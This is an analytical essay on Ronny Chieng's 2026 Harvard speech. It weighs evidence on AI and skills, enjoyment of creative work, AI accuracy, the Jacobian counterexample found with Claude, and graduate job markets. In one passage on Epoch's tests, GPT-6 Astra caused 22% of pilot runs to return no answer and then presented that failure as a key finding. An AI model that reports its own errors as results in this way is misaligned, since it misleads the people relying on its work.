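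*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) separates fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people acquire. Each supports the other in the model, and AI can strengthen or weaken these links. With some settings of the model, people end up knowing more than they would have without AI but reasoning less well about new problems, so it would be hard to say whether they had become "dumber". The model has tipping points, but they depend on how capable AI is and how it affects people. The researchers say that the model doesn't represent differences between individuals, so it can't support a claim about mediocre people in particular.

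Expertise matters most when someone has to catch AI's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a study in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. That fits the Kenyan results and Chieng's advice to learn the craft first.

Effort is more closely related to what people retain afterwards. Cruces and colleagues grouped the participants who had the assistant by how heavily they relied on it and how hard they worked themselves. Heavy users wrote good replies whether or not they worked hard. But on the later questions, which they answered without AI, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the task. People chose how hard to work, so motivation or ability may explain some of this.

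Chieng told the Harvard graduates that they were probably above the escape velocity. That makes sense if the threshold is intelligence, but if it is the ability to tell good work from bad in a particular field, many of them will start their first job below it.

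## Does using AI take the enjoyment out of creative work?

People tend to take less pride in creative work when AI has made most of the decisions, but they seem to lose much less of that pride when they stay involved. With routine writing, copying an AI's answer can be more enjoyable than doing the work, though the next task they do without AI may then feel duller. Most of this evidence comes from students and office workers doing short tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about a professional comedian who loves his job.

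### Two arguments about the fun part

According to Harvard Magazine, Chieng talked about the puzzle of a joke and the self-regard it brings him, then asked, "Why would I want AI to take that away from me?" He then extended the point to all the graduates, asking them not to let AI rob them of the fun part "whatever your chosen profession is", according to the Harvard Gazette.

Improvements in AI could disprove Chieng's separate claim that AI-generated work isn't as good, but not his argument about enjoyment. Someone who copies the answers to a crossword ends up with the same grid as someone who solved it, but has missed the point of doing a crossword.

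AI may threaten people's pride in creative work more than their pleasure in doing it. Part of the self-regard Chieng described probably comes from knowing that most people couldn't have written the joke. If anyone can generate an equally good one in seconds, that part might shrink even for a comedian who never uses AI.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested something close to this. They had 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rate three slogans for a campaign about drinking enough water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told some that a human professional had written them and others that an AI had. They later invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own. People who believed the slogans came from an AI were 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest one, a relative drop of about 13%. The effect came mainly from the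 Dutch participants, and the label barely changed how meaningful people found the task. Knowing that AI can do something may put a few people off trying, though people still play chess decades after computers became better at it.

The actor and screenwriter Seth Rogen made both arguments shortly before Chieng's speech, in remarks to the video news outlet Brut that Complex quotes. He harshly criticized the quality of the AI videos that people post as proof that Hollywood is finished. On writing, he said that anyone whose instinct is to use AI "and not go through that process" shouldn't be a writer. This is harsher than Chieng's view that such people are missing the fun. Rogen's rule seems too strict, since some good writers hate writing and love only having finished.

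Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose work inspired the film *Arrival*, is more concerned with what makes something art. In a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, he argued that art comes from making many choices, and that a person who types a short prompt leaves nearly all of them to the machine. He discussed authorship and artistic decisions again in January 2026, in a conversation subtitled "Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention" (TU Dresden's *Ted Chiang in conversation with Andrew Erickson* (2026)). His argument doesn't depend on the artist enjoying the work, but it overlaps with Chieng's because the choices he wants writers to keep are the ones Chieng enjoys making. It also implies that someone who uses AI could still make art if they made enough of the choices themselves.

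### Can AI write jokes?

The best-known tests of AI humour date from 2024, so they aren't a good guide to how funny today's far more capable models are. Gorenz and Schwarz found that people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes by ordinary members of the public. Mirowski and colleagues reported on workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Most found its comedy bland, though some thought it useful for a rough first draft. Both results can be right, because it's much easier to be funnier than a member of the public than to satisfy a professional. Chieng's argument is about enjoyment, so it would still apply if AI were funnier than he is.

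### Going back to working alone

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments that journalists most often cite on AI and motivation. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that about 3,500 people took part in four experiments, doing tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. Those who switched from ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom.

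Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025) adds that ChatGPT improved the first piece of work but not the second, and that people felt more in control once they worked without it. According to Braun, the researchers attribute the drop in interest to AI making people feel disconnected from a task, because they aren't fully in charge of the result. That doesn't fit the timing very well, since interest fell just as people regained control. The contrast between the two tasks may explain more, since writing an email unaided probably feels slow to someone who has just watched ChatGPT do it. Because interest fell during the unaided work, the drop doesn't show that using ChatGPT was dull.

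Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that compared two ways of using AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that about 270 professionals did a writing task typical of their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some developed their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's output. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

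The people who copied enjoyed the first task more than those who wrote by hand and were happier with the result, by up to 29%. But they felt nearly 20% less ownership of it, much as ChatGPT users in the MIT study eventually did, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. When they had to write the second task themselves, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written by hand from the start. People who developed ideas with AI avoided much of this. The experiment took less than half an hour, so it can't show what months of copying would do.

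Copying was pleasant but made the work feel less worthwhile, so asking people whether they had "fun", the word Chieng used, could miss much of what he was worried about.

### What happens in creative work

Emails and performance reviews are closer to what Chieng mocked than to what he loves. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied fiction instead. They had 285 American students write a 1,000-word story alone, then another with ChatGPT on a second day. They randomly gave each student one of three ways to use it:

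- ChatGPT came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the student could only accept or reject its work.
- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited.
- The student and ChatGPT worked together from beginning to end.

On the second day, students who only approved ChatGPT's work were less satisfied than the other two groups. They rated the flexibility of the process 4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10 when they wrote alone, and neither of the other groups had a comparable fall. The students who only approved ChatGPT's work also expressed less pride in their stories afterwards, and one felt "super removed from the content". Their stories were more alike than the other groups' stories, which would be a serious problem in comedy, where a joke has to surprise people.

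The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the quotations suggest. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's flexibility ratings had changed between the two days, the differences between groups could have been due to chance. They also used ChatGPT 3.5, though they expect the satisfaction gap to persist with better models because people want to exercise judgment and creative control. This is plausible, but people could also find it easier to feel proud of a better draft.

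*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) found that using ChatGPT for a creative writing task clearly reduced enjoyment only among non-native English speakers who had never used it before. The paper's summary, that ChatGPT diminished students' enjoyment, is therefore too general. The study asked 225 students to rate their enjoyment of creative writing before and after the task, and compared four groups of ChatGPT users, divided by native language and previous use. Native speakers who had used ChatGPT before enjoyed and valued writing about as much afterwards, and enjoyment also stayed about the same among students who worked without it.

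The newest evidence covers people's own projects. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports a study in which 250 British adults who regularly used AI each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. The table shows their average ratings out of 7.

| | Made alone | Made with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 |
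| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| How creative the work was | 5.36 | 4.48 |

When the researchers adjusted for effort, the gap in motivation disappeared, but the gap in positive feelings remained. The motivation result fits Chieng's remark about difficult things quite well. If people lose interest because AI leaves them too little to do, someone who uses it and still works hard may lose less interest.

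But these people had chosen when to use AI, and they may have saved it for projects they cared less about. The unaided works included 59 craft, hobby or do-it-yourself projects, compared with 25 of the works made with AI, and people usually take up hobbies because they enjoy them. People may also remember their own efforts too fondly. In another of the experiments, Carson and colleagues prompted about half of 200 Americans to dwell on the parts of their unaided work that they hadn't felt passionate about. This group rated the work hardly lower than people prompted to remember their passion did.

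### People who enjoy their work more with AI

According to Contractor and Reyes, the Middlebury students with access to AI also said they enjoyed learning more than the students without it did. They had spent less of their time writing, which a student who likes finding things out but dislikes writing essays would prefer.

Programmers often say something similar. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 developers at the German software company SAP for four days. They were generally satisfied with AI, particularly for monotonous, repetitive tasks. The paper also cites a survey by Ngwenyama and colleagues that linked GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to greater satisfaction and less frustration at work. But people who like a tool are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show that Copilot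 caused the satisfaction.

Over longer periods, the effects look small. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain was gone two weeks later. They also cite 2026 Finnish research by Bryson and colleagues, in which heavier AI users were no more or less satisfied with their jobs than lighter users, and slightly more engaged. If AI were already making most jobs less enjoyable, the Finnish research should have shown some sign of it.

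### Keeping the puzzle

A defender of AI could accept everything Chieng said about creating and still argue that AI should do the boring parts. A comedian could write the jokes and have AI format the script. The fiction experiment gives this some support, since the students who came up with the idea and outline themselves avoided the clearest losses even though ChatGPT wrote the drafts.

But people can't always separate the puzzle from the drudgery. In a joke, the order of the words is often the whole puzzle, so a comedian who supplies the premise and lets AI write the line gives AI the part that Chieng likes best. AI also creates new chores. All three groups in the fiction experiment spent more time editing than they had when writing alone, and the SAP developers found that dealing with the AI itself took mental effort during heavy programming work.

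People also differ in which part of the work they enjoy. A novelist may love plotting and hate revising, and only the novelist can say which part AI would spoil. Job satisfaction may matter too. In a conference poster, *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) report that AI reduced 408 participants' sense of meaning and ownership, but less so among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Skill may have the opposite effect. Carson and colleagues cite a study of AI music-making, *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, as evidence that experts lose more of their sense of ownership and control than novices do. Chieng is both an expert and happy in his work, so it's hard to predict how he would feel about using AI.

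Without AI, people with no training often wouldn't make the work at all. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved students' writing, especially among non-native English speakers, although the researchers also used ChatGPT to score it. Someone with a story to tell but poor English gains an opportunity, and Chieng ignores such people when he jokes about the untalented bragging. They may feel less of the pride that comes from doing something difficult, and someone who never struggles with a sentence may never discover that they like doing so. Still, a person can enjoy seeing an idea realised without having done all the work, as film directors do.

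### Emails and other work people do for the result

A useful test is whether you would still want to do the work if someone offered you the finished result for free. Chieng would presumably still want to write jokes, but hardly anyone would want to write their own reply about a meeting time. The fact that professionals enjoyed copying AI's text suggests that many people are glad to skip routine writing.

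Chieng's exemption for medicine and physics seems to rest on the same distinction. A chemist might love working out a molecule's structure by hand, but patients' need for the drug matters more than the chemist's fun. If he accepts this, "whatever your chosen profession is" is too broad, because in most jobs other people depend on the result and the worker's enjoyment is only one consideration.

A headliner who enjoys working out jokes can refuse to use AI, but a junior writer whose employer wants twice as many scripts may not have that choice. The value of making things gives people a good reason to keep AI out of some of their work when they can, but it doesn't oblige customers or employers to pay them for working more slowly.

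Even so, some emails are worth writing yourself. Carson and colleagues cite Hass and colleagues (2026), who found that people felt guiltier having AI write an emotionally meaningful message than writing it themselves. A condolence note may not be enjoyable to write, but the recipient values it partly because someone took the trouble.

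## Is AI "always wrong", and can its scientific uses be kept apart from the rest?

Chieng told the graduates that AI is "always wrong", but neither of his two examples shows it making a clear mistake. In the first, he asked AI for the fastest way from New York City to Harvard, and it suggested FlixBus, a cheap coach service. According to Financial Express, he objected that he is a movie star and takes only the Acela, the fast train to Boston. The advice may have been wrong, since the train is usually quicker than the bus, but Chieng was joking about his status and didn't complain about the speed.

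His second example was the "garbage" he said AI produces about Harvard. General, writing for the news site NextShark, quotes him as saying AI claims that Harvard has a $56.9 billion endowment and that its graduate students' union is on strike for a livable wage of $25 an hour. Chieng said this couldn't be true and asked how bad the hallucinations were getting.

Both claims were true. IBTimes UK reports that the endowment was $56.9 billion on 30 June 2025, the largest in higher education, and that the union went on strike on 21 April 2026 after 14 months of stalled negotiations. It also calls the $25 figure accurate, but the only pay demand it describes in detail is a base salary of $55,000 a year, about twice the $26,300 that teaching fellows earned.

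Chieng's joke works only because the facts are true. He was pretending to defend Harvard from a slander while reminding everyone how rich it is and what it pays. If AI had invented the numbers, the joke would only have been a complaint about software. His example of a hallucination is therefore a case in which AI was right and a user refused to believe it.

### How often were the best models right?

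Chieng could easily have found a real mistake. In May and June 2026, around the time he spoke, Google researchers were collecting simple questions that leading models sometimes got wrong. They kept 321 as starting points for a test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes that test. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign.

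The finished exam has 544 questions, in families of four closely related versions. The researchers tested 18 models on each question several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and none of them failed any family completely. But when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions, the five averaged only 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% by this measure, even though it could solve nearly every family at least some of the time.

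These figures don't measure how often AI is wrong in everyday use. The researchers began with the kinds of blunder that people share on social media, and kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it and the failure would look absurd. An ordinary set of easy questions would probably have produced higher scores. Similar selection may explain why "always wrong" gets a laugh, since people post a chatbot's ridiculous answers and rarely its correct ones.

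Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A similar weakness appeared in The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). A reporter gave three AI tools the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. A paid version of Claude answered all 74 correctly. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search tool, got 71 right and one wrong, and left out two that depended on a chart or a graph.

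The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The tools ran with different settings, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests why two people can honestly disagree about how good AI is. Of the 14 mathematics questions it didn't get right, ChatGPT marked 12 as unconfirmed. That is much less dangerous than giving wrong answers, because the student knows which questions still need work.

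### How did they do at real work?

Models are less dependable on longer jobs. The test closest to the email boasts that Chieng mocked is ShellBench, which gives AI agents personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and sometimes phishing attempts. Even the most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but it passed all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. Agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases in one task, and overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases in another.

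Summarising one email and drafting a reply is much easier than running someone's household, so these results don't show that AI is bad at what the boasters in Chieng's speech use it for. But they suggest that letting an agent act on a whole inbox without checking what it does would be unwise.

Working with spreadsheets is another common office use of AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a test in which models had to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

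The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. In November 2026, none of six models met that standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

In the previous round, which Epoch reported in October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The score therefore doesn't mean the models could do two thirds of an employee's job, because someone still had to find and fix each mistake. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier parts.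 For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

The result makes AI look a little worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered and keeps only those that models still fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after finding that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

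### Why does a tool that is usually right need checking?

If an AI gets each step of a 20-step job right 97% of the time, and its mistakes fall at random, it will get the whole job right about 54% of the time (0.97^20). Real mistakes are more predictable than that, so someone who knows that AI misreads pictures, for example, can check the charts first.

A mistake that looks like good work is harder to catch. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager unfamiliar with such experiments might have been impressed by that finding.

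AI can also deny something true. In July 2026 a mathematician using Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude a couple of days later whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that his question was mistaken, because nobody had found a counterexample. Its training data presumably predated the discovery. Cook knew about the discovery, so the answer did not mislead him, but a student might have repeated it.

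So a user needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and rejecting everything is no better than accepting everything. Someone who believed that AI is always wrong would have wrongly concluded that there was no strike. Checking an answer also requires something to compare it with. The people Chieng mocked can't notice that an AI summary of an email left out a question if they read only the summary, however good they are at writing email. His advice to learn the fundamentals first holds up better here than his claim that AI is always wrong.

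### What did he exempt?

Chieng granted that people using AI for breakthroughs in medicine and physics aren't the problem. He was exempting the people and their purposes, but he didn't say which AI systems they use. A listener could easily have pictured two kinds of AI, with clever instruments in laboratories and stupid chatbots everywhere else.

Some scientific AI can be kept apart from the rest. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither it nor the colonoscopy system mentioned earlier is a chatbot, and people could keep using both if every chatbot were shut down.

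The Jacobian result doesn't fit the distinction between scientific and other uses of AI, because the model used to find the counterexample could also be used for everyday tasks such as answering email. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on 20 July 2026, less than eight weeks after the speech. He had found it using Claude Fable 5, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a large language model that Anthropic had released to the general public a few weeks earlier.

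The conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the function doesn't merge points that lie very close together. The conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, was that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can undo the first one. Alpöge's counterexample turns the numbers x, y and z into A, B and C:

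A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, the function could be undone. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so A is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and B and C are both zero. Nobody can tell from the result alone which point it came from, so the function can't be undone.

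In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. More than a thousand terms have to cancel for the determinant to stay constant. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample on the day it was announced, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

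Reliability therefore matters less in this kind of research than in office work. A mathematician can test each candidate a model produces, so one right candidate would settle the question even if the model also produced a thousand wrong ones. In office work, a good email doesn't make up for the wrong ones already sent. Much of medicine is closer to office work, since a doctor often can't confirm a treatment recommendation before acting on it.

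Cook insists that Claude didn't solve the conjecture and was only an inanimate tool, like a piece of chalk. That comparison understates Claude's role, which included suggesting polynomials. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the function. But Cook is right that mathematicians chose the problem and recognised the answer, so they are good examples of the users Chieng was willing to excuse.

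### The same model in the laboratory and the inbox

Chieng didn't list mathematics, but general models have produced results in both fields he named. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems in physics. One concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a simplified model universe turns into a black hole.

The medical example is about gene therapy, which can use a protein shell called a capsid to carry genes into the body. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted in Anthropic's tests. Biologists could use this method to design capsids faster and more cheaply. The method hasn't cured anyone, but it is the kind of work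 the imaginary objector in Chieng's speech wanted to protect.

Mythos is also the closest thing to a separate AI system for science. Organisations must apply to use it for biomedical research, while any paying subscriber can use Fable. But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the main difference is that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists organising a calendar, drafting summaries in the user's email and analysing scientific data as things the same model can do. A company could probably sell a version that blocks email tasks, but the model would still need to read and write well, because scientists have to read papers and explain results. Specialised systems may not remain a way to keep science separate either. Zvi quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 outperformed most purpose-built systems on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed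 robot.

The uses are easier to separate, though not by subject. A physics student who has AI solve every problem set is using it for physics, but is also doing what Chieng warned about. The doctors in the colonoscopy study used AI for medicine, and the researchers still worried that the doctors were losing skill. A hospital might reasonably accept that loss if patients do better overall. An exemption that fits Chieng's argument would cover people who use AI to get a result that others need, but not people who use it to avoid learning something they need to know.

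A teacher or an employer can apply a rule like that without destroying anything. A university could ban AI from its first-year physics assignments and still pay for it in its research laboratories. But destroying the chatbots that write people's emails would also mean destroying the model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture.

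## Is "master AI" better advice for graduates than "destroy AI"?

"Master AI" is better career advice than a literal "destroy AI", because a single graduate can act on it. But it isn't clearly better than what Chieng meant, which was to learn a craft first and then use AI to further it. Several of the speakers who urged graduates to engage with AI would have accepted much of that. They and Chieng disagree mainly about how early and how heavily a beginner should use AI, and there is little direct evidence on that.

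### The case for mastering AI

The text closest to the advice Chieng mocked is *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* (Barak, 2026), an op-ed in the *Crimson*'s commencement issue by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI. Barak told the class to "make sure to master AI and use it as much as you can". He wanted English students as well as programmers to move beyond ChatGPT to coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. He decided to write the op-ed after a senior told him that none of his friends outside computer science used anything more advanced than basic chat.

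Barak appealed mainly to ambition. He expects AI to let people with initiative, creativity and vision succeed without much experience or money, so that a few young people could achieve what once took a company of hundreds. This is a stronger argument than the usual warning about being left behind, because it gives graduates something to do with the tools. However, it is a forecast, and Barak works for a company that sells AI tools.

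According to the University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), Eric Schmidt recalled with regret that he and his colleagues had thought they were adding to a "cathedral of knowledge", only to see people use computers and the internet to divide and outrage one another. He told graduates that AI would certainly shape the world, but that they could still help shape AI. He urged them to protect their judgment and conscience in small decisions about what they build and for whom.

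That is a good reason for people with scruples to work on AI or regulate it, but a weaker reason for everyone else to use it. A marketing assistant who gets very good at prompting gains no say in how anyone trains the next model. Schmidt also undercut his own argument. Aftermath's *The Kids Are All Right*, a hostile article with longer quotations, quotes him as saying that when someone offers you a seat on a rocket ship, "you do not ask which seat, you just get on". People who hope to influence AI's direction should probably ask questions before they join.

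### Garber's balloon

Alan Garber, Harvard's president, addressed the seniors the day before Chieng did. In his *2026 Baccalaureate Remarks* (Harvard University, 2026), he jokes that he and Claude had worked on the speech for days before he decided to write it alone. He then describes a 1903 opinion piece in *The Pittsburgh Gazette*, whose author feared that elevators, railways and telegraphs had brought "an age of little effort". The author's example was a plan for a tethered balloon at the foot of Mont Blanc that would lift tourists to the height of the summit in ten minutes, where they could look down on the climbers toiling up through the snow.

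Garber thinks we now live in an age of balloons, and he doesn't object to all of them. He says some research may be too vast and complex for people to manage without AI, and some skills, such as his own ability to read a slide rule, have lost most of their value. But he insists that effort still matters, and asks the graduates, "Which mountains are still worth climbing?"

Garber hopes that worrying about AI will seem as quaint in a century as railing against a balloon. History can't show that it will. Society survived earlier machines that alarmed people, but the telegraph couldn't write the messages it sent, as AI can. The 1903 writer wasn't obviously wrong about the balloon either, since a passenger gets the view without learning to climb. Garber's comparison also leaves out employment. Tourists and mountaineers don't compete for the same job, but a graduate who chooses the slower way of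 working may have an employer who only wants the result quickly.

Garber never tells the class to master AI. His position is much nearer to Chieng's, with better manners.

### Where do they still disagree?

Chieng's remark about fuel leaves room for graduates to use AI once they have some skill of their own, and he made an exception for scientific research. Barak asked graduates to "treat [AI] critically as citizens", and his promise is only for people who already have initiative, creativity and vision. Schmidt's appeal to judgment is similar to Chieng's appeal to substance and good taste.

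Barak and Chieng disagree about experience. Barak thinks AI can make up for a lack of it, so a beginner should use AI as much as possible now. Chieng thinks a beginner has nothing for AI to add to. How good Barak's advice is also depends on whether skill with AI stays scarce and whether a graduate can manage without it.

David Deming, the Harvard College dean who spoke at the same Class Day as Chieng, is a labour economist who has published on several of these points, but he declined to give advice in his speech. In the text published by Harvard College, he recalled graduating in 2002, when unemployment among new graduates had doubled within a year, and selling magazine subscriptions by phone to pay his rent. He refused to present this as a lesson in grit, which he said would be survivorship bias, like taking financial advice from a lottery winner.

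His warning applies to most graduation speakers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Carnegie Mellon's graduates that they were starting out at the beginning of the AI revolution, as he had at the beginning of the PC revolution. Chieng told Harvard's graduates to follow their passion and not chase money, the Harvard Gazette reports. That worked for him, but audiences rarely hear from comedians who followed their passion and didn't succeed.

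### Will skill with AI stay scarce?

In 2023, Huang told graduates in Taiwan that AI wouldn't take their jobs but that "someone who's an expert with A.I. will" (Shin, 2023, *Nvidia's CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*). Three years later, he told Carnegie Mellon's graduates that AI could bring the power of computing to everyone and close the technology divide, according to a post on Nvidia's own blog (Leib, 2026, *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution*). If AI becomes that easy to use, being able to use it will no longer set anyone apart.

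*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which Deming co-wrote, surveyed almost 14,000 American workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. It showed each worker up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which AI helped with. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one in six. AI use did not exceed 70% for any single task. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI, and a graduate who uses it well could still stand out in many offices.

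That advantage may not last. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, and that using it at work seemed to lead people to use it elsewhere. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, after which people apply it widely. If so, latecomers can catch up, although a small one-off effort is also worth making now. The survey measured use, not skill, so it can't distinguish someone who has AI tidy up emails from the ambitious builder Barak had in mind.

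The evidence on what employers wanted in 2026 is much weaker. Sami Wargo, a new digital media graduate of Marquette University, told the Associated Press that she had applied for about 30 jobs and that many of the advertisements said applicants must "collaborate with AI". She also said in the report, which Fortune carried, that she didn't know what this meant and that most of her classes had banned AI. Her experience shows that some employers asked for people who could work with AI, but not whether they tested for that skill or paid more for it.

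Employers may end up paying more for what AI doesn't do. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) models jobs as bundles of tasks. When AI takes over one task, the others matter more, and the paper projects that pay will rise for social skills and fall for analytical skills. Deming makes a similar case for teamwork and decision-making in the Kenan Institute's *Q&A with David Deming*. Freund and Mann's pay changes are projected, not observed, but they suggest that even a graduate who thinks only about pay shouldn't spend all their time on AI.

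### What has AI done to graduate hiring?

Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. As Deming's story shows, graduates can face a terrible job market for reasons unrelated to AI, so the rise alone is weak evidence that AI caused it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work LLMs could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The researchers say this leaves young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below where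 it would be had it kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10). They found no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other possible causes. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

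| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the gap most. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted gap is larger than AI's effect. But if AI mainly affects work that requires a degree, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and don't claim to have shown causation. They also report that the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and that exposed occupations were already on a different path from other occupations around the pandemic.

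Bick and colleagues' survey gives another reason for caution. Depending on the measure, exposure scores account for only 5% to 53% of the differences between occupations in how many workers use AI. Clerical jobs, for example, tend to have high scores but relatively low use. Bick and colleagues also think that measures built from chatbot logs are probably inaccurate for ranking occupations. That weakens the payroll study's finding, based on records of Claude use, that young people's employment fell where people mostly had AI do tasks for them but not where they mostly used it to assist their own work.

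Researchers also differ on how the jobs disappear. In the payroll data, employers hired fewer young people but didn't lose or dismiss more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in work exposed to AI. Deming and the economist Lawrence Summers reported early signs of disruption after studying a century of changes in American occupations, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025). Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the research on employers' demand for labour inconclusive and any finding from current data a weak signal about the future.

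None of these studies shows that graduates who were good with AI found jobs more easily. Payroll records list a person's age and job title but not how well they use AI. If a firm has stopped hiring juniors because AI does the junior work, a junior who is excellent with AI may still not get an interview.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks but adds to the value of what they learn through practice. This would favour Chieng's "mastery". But people usually get that practice in the junior jobs that employers are filling less often.

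### Knowing the field or knowing the tool

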